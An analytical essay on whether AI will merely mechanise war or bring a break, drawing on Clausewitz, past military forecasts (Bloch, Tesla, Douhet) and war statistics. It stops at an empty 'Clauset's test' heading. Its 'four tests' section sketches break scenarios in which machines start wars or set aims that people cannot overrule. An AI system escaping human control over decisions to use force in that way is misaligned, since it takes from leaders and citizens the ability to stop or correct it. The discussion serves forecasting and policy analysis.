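# Will AI only make human war and politics more mechanised? The case for continuity and its use in forecasting

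## What does it mean to say that AI will only mechanise human conflict?

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones and organise supply, and the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have all involved it. Some people expect AI to change the means of war, politics and religion but not their motives, basic patterns or actors (such as states, parties and faiths). This view is the continuity claim. Others expect a break, after which the old patterns no longer predict what happens. They think machines will take over decisions that people have always made, or will free rulers from needing their people.

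Writers on military AI often assume continuity without arguing for it. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on military automation, observes that much of the ethical and strategic debate treats the nature of war as constant and discusses only the adoption of new weapons. In *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, the French researcher de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) suggests a motto for the continuity school from the novel *The Leopard*: everything must change so that nothing changes. She questions the school's premise that technology is neutral and makes armies more efficient without affecting what they fight for. She thinks AI changes war because it changes the judgement and sense of responsibility of the people who fight.

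### Four propositions

The claim is easier to examine in parts. It bundles together four propositions:

- Motives persist. People will go on fighting over territory, security, wealth, status and belief.
- The same kinds of actor persist. States, parties, armed movements and religious bodies will still do the organising and the fighting.
- Institutions adapt. Armies, parliaments, courts and churches will absorb the new machines and go on doing their old jobs.
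- The frequency and scale of conflict stay within their historical range.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. For example, a weapon could be so destructive that governments stopped fighting each other even though their old quarrels remained. Motives, actors and institutions would persist, but the frequency of war would fall below its historical range.

The military historian Strachan (2026) mostly agrees with the continuity school about institutions but offers much less reassurance about the scale of violence. In *War and Technology*, he judges the past effect of new technology on war to be "more evolutionary than revolutionary", because armies must fit each new system in among old ones and because enemies adapt. He thinks armies are already adapting to AI, for instance by moving civilian specialists closer to the front. Yet he expects future combat between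 human soldiers to be more violent. Britain's 2025 defence review referred to tripling the army's lethality, and the goal of a recent American exercise was to take out 1,500 targets a day.

De Roucy-Rochegonde instead challenges continuity by pointing to changes in who takes part in conflict. By her figures, ten non-state armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, and 469 used them in attacks in 2025. In March 2026 the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde reads this as a private firm exercising a veto, in practice, over how a state uses a military capability. A defender of continuity can answer that insurgents and arms makers have long taken part in war, and that the English East India Company once kept its own army. That answer seems right about the armed groups.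 It is less convincing about a supplier whose consent a state needs to use its own weapons, although a government that blacklists such a supplier clearly still expects to prevail.

Institutions could fail even if motives and actors stayed the same. The laws of war depend on finding someone to hold responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom de Roucy-Rochegonde cites, has argued that autonomous systems can cause harm for which no identifiable person can be held fully responsible. If courts and armies found no way to assign responsibility for such harm, the laws of war could stop working even while the same states fought over the same borders.

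The proposition about motives is the most likely of the four to be true, but also the least informative. A ruler who sought conquest for the same reasons as past rulers, but with an army of machines, would confirm it regardless of what happened to everyone else.

### Muscle, sensing, choice

To mechanise conflict is to hand tasks in it from people or animals to machines. This has happened in a rough sequence, starting with physical work, where engines replaced legs and horses. Engines have not always made armies advance faster. An essay published by the Hoover Institution cites the historian Trevor Dupuy's finding that Napoleon's army advanced on Moscow at about 14 kilometres a day in 1812, and Hitler's armoured forces at about 10 in 1941. Machines next took on sensing, as with radar, which finds aircraft that no lookout could see.

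Choosing targets is the latest task to pass to machines. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy revealed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, sees handing choice to machines as one more step in the same direction. He points out that landmines already kill without human intervention, and that the novelty lies in how many tasks AI can automate and how complex they are. The continuity school can also point to a long history of growing distance between fighter and target, from the sling and the bow to the missile and the drone. But de Roucy-Rochegonde notes that machines first removed the soldier's body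 from the fight, then his gaze, and now his awareness of the strike. There is also little left to hand over once machines move, look and select. People still decide whether to go to war and what the war is for, and neither engines nor radar came close to taking over those decisions.

### The nature and character of war

Most of this debate borrows its vocabulary from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who wrote in the years after the Napoleonic wars. Clausewitz, in *On War*, describes war as a duel on an extensive scale, an act of force by which each side tries to impose its will on the other. He finds three elements in it. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, explains them usefully one by one:

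- Passion covers violence, hatred and enmity. A war needs hostile intentions, which are political. Hostile feelings usually come along as well, in varying strength.
- Chance covers everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. Clausewitz called the drag "friction", and traced it to danger, exhaustion, poor information and bad luck.
- Policy is the purpose that war serves. War is an instrument, and political leaders have to judge what kind of war they are starting.

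The nature of war is what is true of every war, which for Clausewitz means these three elements. Its character is how people fight a given war, with the weapons, organisations and laws of their time. (The tidy contrast may be younger than its reputation. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, doubts that the idea is as old as Clausewitz.)

Alloui-Cros argues that AI changes the character of war but not its nature, with machines handling more of the practical detail while people keep the politics, the ethics and the passions. Compagnoni accepts this for the AI of the early 2020s but not for a machine far more intelligent than people. Such a machine might know and calculate so well that it met almost no friction. Automated forces might also escalate so quickly that policy had little influence once fighting had begun. Compagnoni suspects that, of friction, policy and passion,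 only passion might survive. In 2018 James Mattis, then US defence secretary, voiced a similar doubt about whether the nature of war is fixed.

Even if the nature of war stays the same, much about war can still change. *No Guarantees When It Comes to War*, an essay from the Association of the United States Army, cites the passage in which Clausewitz calls war "more than a true chameleon", and takes it to mean that the three elements are always present while the relations among them vary from age to age. A dictator who sent robots against a neighbour out of hatred, for a political purpose and with an uncertain result, would be waging war as Clausewitz understood it, even though he might no longer need an army of citizens.

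### General-purpose technologies and diffusion

The continuity school's favourite comparisons are with steam and electricity, which economists class as general-purpose technologies. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives three criteria for such a technology. It must have great room for continual improvement. It must be pervasive, with many different uses in many industries; screws do not qualify, because they are used everywhere but only to fasten things. And its large gains must come from redesigning the other technologies it works with. For example, factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The main benefits came when they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Ding and Dafoe think AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology on a level with electricity.

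Rebuilding takes time, which is why diffusion matters. Diffusion is the spread of an invention into everyday use by organisations and people. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Diffusion starts when individuals use such tools to make simple apps of their own. Ding and Dafoe found that electrical innovations needed many decades to spread across the branches and divisions of armed forces.

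A few years without upheaval are therefore weak evidence for continuity, since a general-purpose technology would look unimpressive that early anyway. Slow arrival also does not show that the eventual effects will be familiar. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the continuity school wrongly infers continuity with past technologies from gradual impact. The objection is logically sound, but it gives no positive reason to expect a break from the past.

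### The weak form, the strong form and who holds them

The continuity claim has a weak form, that change will be large but of a familiar kind, and a strong form, that nothing that matters will change. The strong form is a common attitude, but writers who defend continuity in print nearly always hold the weak one.

Among military historians, Strachan holds it about the past and hedges about the future, naming three things that could yet bring a revolution: the actual use of nuclear weapons, software that joins up forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and AI that outperforms human thinking in general. Among computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold it in their paper "AI as Normal Technology", with a caution that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes: "To view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". The comparison they have in mind is with electricity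 or the internet, and as Ethan Zuckerman summarises it in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), neither of those required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics. (Zuckerman is sympathetic, but objects that "normal" suggests machines whose behaviour people can understand.)

Several experts canvassed by Elon University have made similar points. In *Survey X* (2018), the researcher danah boyd called AI a tool that people will use for all sorts of purposes, "including in the pursuit of power". In *Essays Part III* (2025), from the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center, the internet pioneer Anriette Esterhuysen expected major changes but no "fundamental" ones to how humans behave. The futurist Jim Dator wrote in the same collection that all technology changes the species and that AI is "in no way unique" in doing so, though he too expected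 considerable change.

These are individual opinions, and they may not be typical even of the people Elon asks. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to its latest canvassing but did not draw a random sample. According to Columbia Gorge News, 56% of those who answered expected a significantly more advanced AI to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording is too loose to show that a majority expects a break with the past, because it doesn't separate control from influence, which newspapers already have over most political decisions.

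### Four tests of a break

Almost any development looks familiar if it is described generally enough, so the weak form is worth arguing about only if it rules something out. Four tests identify what it rules out.

| Test | Continuity | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Do humans still decide on war and its aims? | People choose the war and its purpose, even if machines choose targets | Machines start wars or set their aims, and people cannot in practice overrule them |
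| Do rulers still need many people? | Rulers depend on soldiers, workers and officials who can refuse | A few people with machines can fight, police and produce without them |
| Do wars stay within their historical range of frequency and size? | Wars remain about as common and as deadly as in some past period | Wars become far rarer, far more common or far deadlier than in any known period |
| Can one actor gain lasting dominance? | Rivals copy or counter every lead | One state, firm or person holds a lead that rivals can neither copy nor counter |

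The continuity school has a good case at present that humans still decide whether to use force. AI helps armies collect, interpret and rank information, but it has no part in that political choice. By this standard, the killings near Bakhmut were a step in mechanisation rather than a break, because machines picked out the soldiers in a war that a government had chosen. The speed of automated warfare is harder to reconcile with continuity. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other and back down, but de Roucy-Rochegonde fears that two automated forces could leave their leaders minutes or seconds. An accidental war would not be enough to count as a break, since people have blundered into wars without machines, but leaders losing the ability to stop what machines had begun would be.

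Hannah Arendt warned in 1970 that an army of robots might let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the press of a button, and so overturn the rule that violence ultimately depends on the support of others. There are signs of movement in that direction. Strachan remarks that software is cheaper for governments than bringing back conscription and causes less political trouble. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position with robots and drones alone. But the retired American general Mark Milley expected in 2024 that robots would make up 25 to 30% of US forces by 2039, which would leave most of the force human. The test also applies outside the army, to everyone whose labour and taxes keep a state going.

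The range of past wars is wide and its limits are uncertain. Strachan points out that no accurate figures exist for losses before 1815, and that estimates of deaths in the Second World War have risen from about 45 million to 60 million or more. Because the upper limit is so uncertain, only a very large departure from the range would be detectable. Continuity need not be good news, since a war that killed ten million people would count as continuity. An end to war would be a welcome break from it. The result also depends on the measure used, because deaths can fall as a share of world population while the number of dead rises.

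Dominance counts only if it lasts. The United States alone had the atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one four years later. Strachan reports that believers in very powerful AI expect the United States and China to pull so far ahead that no other country could stand against them. That would be a contest between two superpowers, like the Cold War, and the test is whether one of them could then shut out the other. Ding and Dafoe give some reason to take lasting leads seriously. They argue that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them, and reject the common view that these technologies spread quickly and even out military power. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to keep up with Britain.

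## What did earlier machines do to war, and what had people predicted?

The best evidence for the continuity claim is historical. For centuries people have predicted that some new machine would end war or remove humans from it, and humans have kept fighting. But several of these forecasters understood the machines very well, and the officers who dismissed them often made worse predictions.

### Gunpowder

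Guns reached Europe in the early fourteenth century. In the *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli reports a contemporary opinion that artillery would eventually decide wars. He disagreed because he thought good infantry would still win battles, but he believed that no wall, however thick, could withstand artillery for more than a few days.

He was roughly right about infantry. Early handguns took so long to load that cavalry could ride down the men who carried them. Commanders therefore placed these men beside pikemen, whose long spears kept the horses off, and the two fought side by side for about two hundred years. The arrangement ended around 1700, after the bayonet let musketeers turn their guns into short pikes.

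He was wrong about walls, because engineers responded to cannon by building low, thick ramparts and angled bastions, from which the defenders' own guns could sweep every approach. An attacker now had to surround a town and starve it while holding off any army that came to relieve it, which took far more men. Armies grew, and so did the taxes and the number of officials needed to support them. Some states could not keep up. Siena spent so much on new fortifications that it could not afford the troops to man them, and it fell to a neighbouring city.

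This account of fortresses and armies comes from the historian Geoffrey Parker and is one side of a long debate over an early modern "military revolution", which Michael Roberts opened with a lecture in Belfast in 1955. Few scholars had looked for a revolution before then. Parker's early article *The Military Revolution, 1560–1660: A Myth?* recalls that when Sir Charles Oman in 1937 dismissed the sixteenth century as a dull period, nobody dared to disagree. Roberts gave more weight to drill than to fortresses. Black's *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?* explains that Roberts traced the change to new tactics and training in the Dutch and Swedish armies between 1560 and 1660. For example, musketeers learned to fire by ranks, each rank reloading while the others shot.

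Critics have dated the revolution both earlier and later. Jeremy Black puts the key change between 1660 and 1710, when European armies grew fastest. Clifford Rogers sees several revolutions in a row, starting with an infantry revolution in the fourteenth century. In *European Warfare 1494-1660 and the Military Revolution*, Black also complains that the idea has kept attention on Spain, Sweden, Italy and the Low Countries at the expense of the British Isles and Eastern Europe. In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, Parker (2022) now describes episodes of intense change within a long process of adaptation. That is a sensible compromise, but it also shows how hard it would have been for anyone in 1550 to tell whether a revolution was under way.

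The people who expected artillery to dominate war had not considered what defenders would build against it. The growth of armies matters even more for the continuity claim. Guns made each soldier deadlier, but rulers ended up needing more soldiers. Parker estimated that the forces of the leading European states grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710.

### Bloch and the war of 1914

Jan Bloch was a Warsaw banker and railway financier who left business and spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The English abridgement of 1899, *Is War Now Impossible?*, opens with an interview he gave to the journalist W. T. Stead. Bloch was concerned with war between the great powers of Europe, not colonial expeditions, which he called "frontier brawls". He argued that the powers' armies could not win such a war, their economies could not bear it, and their political systems would not survive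 it.

His argument started with the rifle. Firearms had improved very little for centuries, and the cannon at Trafalgar in 1805 were not much different from those England used against the Spanish Armada in 1588. Then several improvements came at almost the same time. A soldier with a magazine rifle could fire half a dozen shots without stopping to reload. Smokeless powder hid him, so men a mile away would see their neighbours fall without knowing where the shots came from. The new bullets flew nearly flat, about five feet above the ground, and could hit anyone along their path, whereas older bullets had arced over anyone between the shooter and the target. Because the new bullets were smaller, a Russian soldier who had carried 84 cartridges into battle in 1877 could now carry 170.

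Bloch calculated that 100 men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed the last 300 yards, and that an attacker would need to outnumber the defender by about eight to one. He therefore expected every soldier to dig in, and battles to last for days and settle nothing. There would be dreadful slaughter at first, until armies learned what the new weapons could do, and then a stalemate in which both sides had to keep paying for and feeding their armies. He predicted "not fighting, but famine", followed by bankruptcy and social collapse.

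Bloch put his case to British officers at the Royal United Service Institution in London in June 1901. According to History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, one colonel complained that he had "wiped the floor with us cavalry", and a retired engineer general accused him of namby-pamby humanitarianism. Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle made a better objection. He said huge casualties had not stopped wars before, and he did not see why they should now.

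The officers knew how deadly the last few hundred yards had become, but they thought heavier artillery and better training would get their men across. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 encouraged them, because Japanese frontal attacks succeeded. A British artillery captain wrote in 1906 that the offensive had always succeeded there. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart later drew the opposite lesson from the same battles, which he thought had plainly shown the power of machine guns, trenches and barbed wire. Evidence from the war did not settle the argument, because each side could find in it what it had expected.

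In 1914 the western front soon became much what Bloch had described. He had overlooked indirect fire, in which heavy guns hit targets their crews cannot see, but History Today judges that this made little difference to his predictions. The British general and theorist J. F. C. Fuller called Bloch's picture of battle exact, and agreed that famine had finally decided the war. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell. Yet the great powers did fight, and for more than four years. Bloch had supposed that governments able to foresee ruin would avoid it. He also expected economies to break down much sooner than they did. So did the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who feared in July 1914 that a general war would bring the complete collapse of European credit and industry.

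*Imagined War*, a 2025 encyclopedia article by Morgan-Owen, reports that historians now doubt that Europeans expected to be home by Christmas, a belief popular histories often contrast with Bloch's. German planners wanted a quick campaign because they feared a long one would favour their enemies. Their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, kept his armies out of the Netherlands so that Germany could keep importing goods through Dutch territory if the war dragged on. The British Admiralty soon ordered warships that could not enter service before mid-1915. According to the article, the phrase about Christmas began as a criticism of men who had not yet enlisted.

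Judging by the newer history, many of Europe's leaders shared at least some of Bloch's pessimism and chose war anyway, so their ignorance can't fully explain his mistake. Morgan-Owen points to the fear of looking weak, which weighed on leaders in both Vienna and St Petersburg. Forecasts that some machine will make war too terrible to fight assume that foreseeing a disaster will prevent it, but in this case a correct forecast did not.

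### Machines in place of soldiers

Nikola Tesla, the electrical inventor, had also once believed that powerful enough guns would stop war, but by 1900 he had changed his mind. In a magazine essay, *The Problem Of Increasing Human Energy*, he asked readers to imagine living when gunpowder was new and the knight's armour had become ridiculous. He wrote that they would surely have thought war was finished, yet gunpowder had stimulated it. He did not think that strong defences would end war either. He expected the flying machine very soon, and wrote that after it arrived "men will fight on merrily".

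His own solution was to take soldiers out of the fighting. All existing weapons needed people to operate them, so people would die, and he thought bloodshed kept alive the passions that led to more war. He had already built a small boat that he could steer without wires. He said it had a "borrowed mind" because its operator did the thinking. He predicted that later machines would have minds of their own, carry out orders given far in advance, and learn from experience. Armies would shrink until only machines fought, with the nations looking on as "interested, ambitious spectators", and he expected lasting peace to follow.

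Tesla's prediction about machines was remarkable, and Ding and Dafoe say in the 2021 draft of their study that it may be coming true a century late. But he did not explain why a country whose machines had lost should accept the result. If war is a way of imposing one's will on an enemy, as Clausewitz held, a government that has lost its machines can still resist with its people, and the winner then has a reason to turn its own machines on those people.

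Fuller and Liddell Hart made a more modest forecast between the world wars. Fuller had planned tank operations in 1917 and 1918, and once wrote that the right weapons make up 99% of victory. Both men thought the mass conscript army was obsolete. They expected that a smaller professional force in tanks, supported by aircraft, could break through the front and reach the headquarters and supply lines behind it, which would leave the enemy's infantry without orders or food, however large it was. Charles de Gaulle made a similar case in France in 1934, and asked for a professional armoured army of 100,000 men.

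A version of this worked in May 1940, when Germany defeated France in six weeks with ten armoured divisions leading the 135 or so it had committed in the west. But the other divisions mostly walked, with horses pulling their guns and wagons. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union a year later, it sent more than three million men and at least 600,000 horses. The Soviet Union put over 30 million people into uniform during the war and lost nearly nine million of them. These mass armies were larger than the conscript armies of 1914.

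Fuller and Liddell Hart were right about how armour would break a front, but wrong to expect that armies would therefore get smaller. One reason is that Fuller's scheme worked best against an enemy who had no answer to it, and by 1942 every major army had tanks, mines and anti-tank guns. The fighting became a contest in replacing losses, which favoured the side with more men and more factories. The machines also needed people to maintain them. Britain set up a corps of electrical and mechanical engineers for this in 1942, and Ding and Dafoe note that it had 158,000 officers and men by May 1945.

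### Bombing and morale

Other theorists hoped to avoid trench warfare by using aircraft. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that aircraft should ignore the enemy's army and attack the cities behind it. He thought that nothing could stop bombers, and that civilians under attack would soon force their government to make peace. Liddell Hart made much the same argument in 1925. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. According to ThePrint's summary of the historian Lawrence Freedman's book on past forecasts of war, strategists had long searched for a decisive first blow, and they now aimed it at civilians.

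British planners estimated from the few German air raids of the First World War that each ton of bombs would cause about fifty casualties. In 1937 they expected sixty days of bombing to kill 600,000 people. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole of the Second World War. Doctors had also prepared for a wave of psychiatric casualties, which never came.

Germany is the harder test, because Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand civilians there and destroyed the centres of most large cities. At the end of the war, American investigators studied what the bombing had achieved. Their report, the *United States Strategic Bombing Survey*, found that morale had fallen badly and that Germans had lost faith in victory, but that they had kept working efficiently as long as they had the equipment and materials to do so. German arms production rose until the middle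 of 1944.

Douhet predicted that bombing would make people so miserable and afraid that they would press their government for peace. Bombing did make them miserable and afraid, but people in a police state had no safe way to protest, and most still needed their wages and rations. In Britain, where people could have protested freely, no large peace movement appeared either.

That conclusion applies to the theory about morale, but bombing had other effects. Attacks on oil plants and railways badly damaged the German war effort in 1944 and 1945. The survey also concluded, in a passage that Ding and Dafoe quote, that systematic attacks on the German power supply would have crippled industry, although the Allies had lowered the priority of that target. Japan is a harder case to judge because it surrendered in August 1945 after firebombing, a naval blockade, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration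 of war, and historians still argue over which of these mattered most.

Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through was also wrong, at least as a general rule. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry heard rumours that Germany had a death ray, and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could be used as a weapon. He thought it unlikely and proposed using them to find aircraft instead, which led to radar.

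### Electricity

Watson-Watt's answer fits a pattern that Ding and Dafoe found throughout the military history of electricity. Their theory predicted that a general-purpose technology would change armed forces through many scattered uses more than through any single weapon, that much of the benefit would come indirectly through industry, and that all this would take a long time.

To test it, they followed electrical inventions from the middle of the nineteenth century to the end of the First World War. They read engineers' trade journals, officers' writings, and the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription at a tribunal in Middlesex. For comparison, they also studied the submarine, which appeared in the same period but had few uses outside naval combat. They compared Britain with Russia on both technologies.

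People at the time expected electrical weapons. In 1889 one trade paper imagined engines delivering electric shocks on the battlefield, and in 1896 another publication predicted destructive rays. The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful enough electrical weapon would bring world peace. None of these things appeared. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and better gunnery. On the new dreadnought battleships, electrical instruments and communications let a central control station direct all the heavy guns together at long range.

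Experts missed this too. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, had argued for electricity as hard as anyone in the US Navy. Yet in 1904, the year Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in battle, he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the First World War the British tracked German ships and submarines by their radio signals, and one naval historian rated this the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats.

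Decades often passed between an invention and its full use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy worldwide network, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Hertz also discovered that radio waves reflect, which is the basis of radar, but radar did not become important until the 1940s. In American factories, electric motors rose from under 5% of installed horsepower in 1899 to 55% in 1919, and the large gains in productivity came only in the 1920s. Submarines spread much faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

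People caused some of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Skilled people were also scarce. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month but could earn about $100 in a civilian job.

The comparison between Britain and Russia supports the claim that armed forces need a strong civilian industry behind them. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow its marching orders, and took about 100,000 prisoners. General backwardness does not seem to explain this, since the performance of Russia's submarines was much closer to that of Britain's. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships during the war, and one class of Russian boats sank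 eight in 1916 and 1917. The 2021 draft mentions, however, that Russia had relied on Germany for its submarines' engines, so weak industry held them back as well.

Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can prove only so much. Their choice of examples also exaggerates some of the delays. Their example of electrically fired guns on land is the minigun, which the US Army bought in quantity in the 1960s, but they do not show that armies had wanted such a weapon decades earlier. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date deserves little weight because electrification required building power stations and laying cables, whereas much AI software can run on existing computers and networks. The draft also cites evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have brought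 benefits sooner. Ding and Dafoe's finding that observers concentrated on spectacular weapons and overlooked communications seems more reliable.

### The revolution in military affairs

By the 1990s the new general-purpose technology was the computer. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army in six weeks and lost fewer than one in 3,000 of its soldiers. Many American strategists concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun, by which they meant that new technology, combined with new doctrine and organisation, could permanently change how wars are fought.

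Andrew Krepinevich, a former US Army officer, gave the idea its best-known historical form in "Cavalry to Computer" (1994). He counted ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the longbow and pike to nuclear weapons. In his account, a revolution happens when new technology appears and armed forces build it into weapons and other systems, find new ways of fighting with them, and reorganise to do so. New equipment alone is not enough. In 1940 France and Britain also had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany used them far more effectively. Krepinevich argued that all four elements together can make an armed force at least ten times as effective. He thought that sensors, computers and precision weapons had started another revolution, which was still at an early stage.

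Admiral William Owens, a former second-ranking officer in the American armed forces, thought that networks of sensors could let commanders see almost everything on a large battlefield. If he was right, much of the friction that Clausewitz described would disappear, and small forces could win quickly with few losses.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thought that this misread the Gulf War. The coalition had far better equipment, but the Iraqis also made elementary mistakes, such as failing to dig their tanks in properly or to post sentries in front of their positions. Biddle used computer simulations of one tank battle, known as 73 Easting, to separate the two causes. American losses rose steeply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also rose when the Americans lacked their advanced sights. The low American losses in the real battle had therefore depended on both superior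 technology and an unskilled enemy.

In *Military Power* (2004) Biddle turned this into a general theory. He argued that by 1918 armies had found a way to survive the firepower Bloch had described. Soldiers spread out, used the terrain for cover, and moved in small groups while artillery and machine guns forced the enemy to take cover. Defenders arranged their forces in depth and held back reserves. Biddle called these methods the "modern system". Armies that have mastered it suffer much less from each improvement in weapons, because most of their men are hard to see and hit. New technology therefore widens the gap between these armies and unskilled ones, which suffer more with every improvement, but it does less to change the result when both sides are skilled.

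He tested the theory on battles where its predictions differed from those of theories based on equipment. In March 1918, technology should have favoured the defenders, but German infantry using the new methods broke through the British front. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks and control of the air. They should have broken through, but the deep defence the Germans had prepared stopped them.

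Another test came in Afghanistan in March 2002, when American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley. The Americans had first searched the battlefield, about ten kilometres by ten, with every sensor they had. By Biddle's account, they had found fewer than half of the enemy positions before their infantry ran into the rest. The fighters had no advanced technology, but they had dispersed and hidden, much as the soldiers of 1918 learned to do.

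Iraq then exposed another weakness in the optimistic forecasts, which had overlooked what might follow a successful invasion. In 2003 a fairly small American-led force reached Baghdad in three weeks, as believers in the revolution would have expected, but the insurgency that followed kept well over 100,000 American troops in the country for years. Freedman repeatedly finds this omission in earlier predictions. Gulf News' *Mayhem through the centuries* summarises his book as saying that forecasters expect a surprise knockout blow and tend to neglect what happens if it fails to bring a quick victory.

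Biddle's argument is more persuasive for land battles between the 1910s and the early 2000s, though he and Krepinevich agree that equipment achieves little without new ways of using it. Biddle's theory covers land warfare and explains much less about fighting at sea or in the air, where there are fewer places to hide. It also assumes that soldiers have to learn their skills slowly and at great expense. AI-controlled machines that could disperse, hide and coordinate as well as trained infantry would give a government those skills along with the equipment.

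### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | What it got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| War will come down to artillery (an opinion that Machiavelli reported) | Every army came to need guns | New fortresses blunted them, and armies grew |
| A great war is impossible (Bloch) | Trenches, deadlock, hunger and the fall of empires | Governments fought anyway, for four years |
| Machines will fight while nations watch (Tesla) | Remote-controlled and self-directed weapons | People remained both fighters and targets |
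| Small mechanised armies will replace mass armies (Fuller, Liddell Hart) | Armour broke through in 1940 | Both sides mechanised, and mass armies decided the war |
| Bombing will break civilian morale (Douhet) | Air forces bombed cities on a huge scale | Frightened people kept working |
| Electricity will supply decisive weapons (the press of the 1890s) | Electricity did change war | The change came through radio, gunnery and industry |
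| Sensors and networks will give quick, cheap victories (Owens) | Very one-sided battles in 1991 and 2003 | Skilled enemies hid, and insurgents fought on |

Most of these forecasters judged machines well. Bloch knew what a magazine rifle could do, and Tesla described autonomous weapons when few people had seen a motor car. But the forecasters misjudged how people would respond. They did not expect enemies to copy or hide from the new weapon, governments to accept ruin, or civilians to carry on under bombardment. Rulers also still needed large numbers of people, at least in the biggest wars, and several of the machines increased that need.

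These predictions may be famous partly because they failed, so the table does not show how often forecasts about war go wrong in general. It does show that people, including clever people with good evidence, have long been tempted to conclude that a new machine would end war or replace soldiers.

Forecasts that the next war would resemble the last have done no better. The Russian general Mikhail Dragomirov insisted that the bayonet would always decide battles, although by Bloch's figures cold steel had caused only about 1% of German deaths in the war of 1870–71. In 1906, five years after Bloch lectured at the same institution, a British brigadier said that the army wanted "a great deal more cavalry" and that he favoured the lance. In the 1930s the French army prepared for another slow war of artillery and fortified lines, and Germany beat it in six weeks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing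 The Future of War* says that forecasters sometimes asked the right questions but often made spectacularly wrong assumptions, which was equally true of those who expected continuity and those who predicted change.

The record therefore supports only a narrow version of the continuity claim. People kept starting wars for political reasons and fighting them in large numbers, whatever machines they had. But if a British officer in 1900 had relied on continuity to predict what the next war would be like, how long it would last and how many people it would kill, he would have been badly wrong on all three.

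## Has new technology changed how often wars happen and how deadly they are?

Counts of wars are fairer evidence than famous forecasts. If new machines had made war much rarer or much deadlier, the change should appear in two centuries of records, which cover wars fought with weapons from muskets to guided missiles. These records directly test the claim that the frequency and scale of conflict stay within their historical range. Statisticians disagree about how to interpret them, mainly because a few enormous wars caused most of the deaths.

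### Richardson's model

In the 1940s, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published studies of how often people had killed each other since 1820 and how many had died. He proposed two rules for wars.

Under Richardson's rule for timing, wars begin at random but at a steady average rate, a pattern mathematicians call a Poisson process. The chance of a new war is the same every year, however long it has been since the last one. Random events are unevenly spaced, so several wars sometimes begin in one year and none in the next ten. A quiet decade is therefore poor evidence that the average rate has changed.

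His rule for size is a power law. The probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α, where a larger α makes large wars rarer, so the chance of a war killing more than x people is proportional to x^−(α−1). If α is 1.5, that chance is inversely proportional to the square root of x, and multiplying x by ten divides the chance by about 3.2. Of 100 wars that each killed at least 10,000 soldiers, about 32 would reach 100,000 deaths, 10 would reach a million and 3 would reach ten million.

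The sizes of wars have a heavier tail than most familiar quantities. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) imagines Americans whose heights follow a power law but have the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones, then a giant who sharply raised the average. Likewise, a long run of small wars is little evidence that wars have become less deadly.

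In Richardson's model, the rate at which wars begin and the exponent for the distribution of their sizes both stay constant over time. The model has no variable for weapons, and it expresses the continuity claim numerically, at least for the frequency and scale of wars.

### Clauset's test

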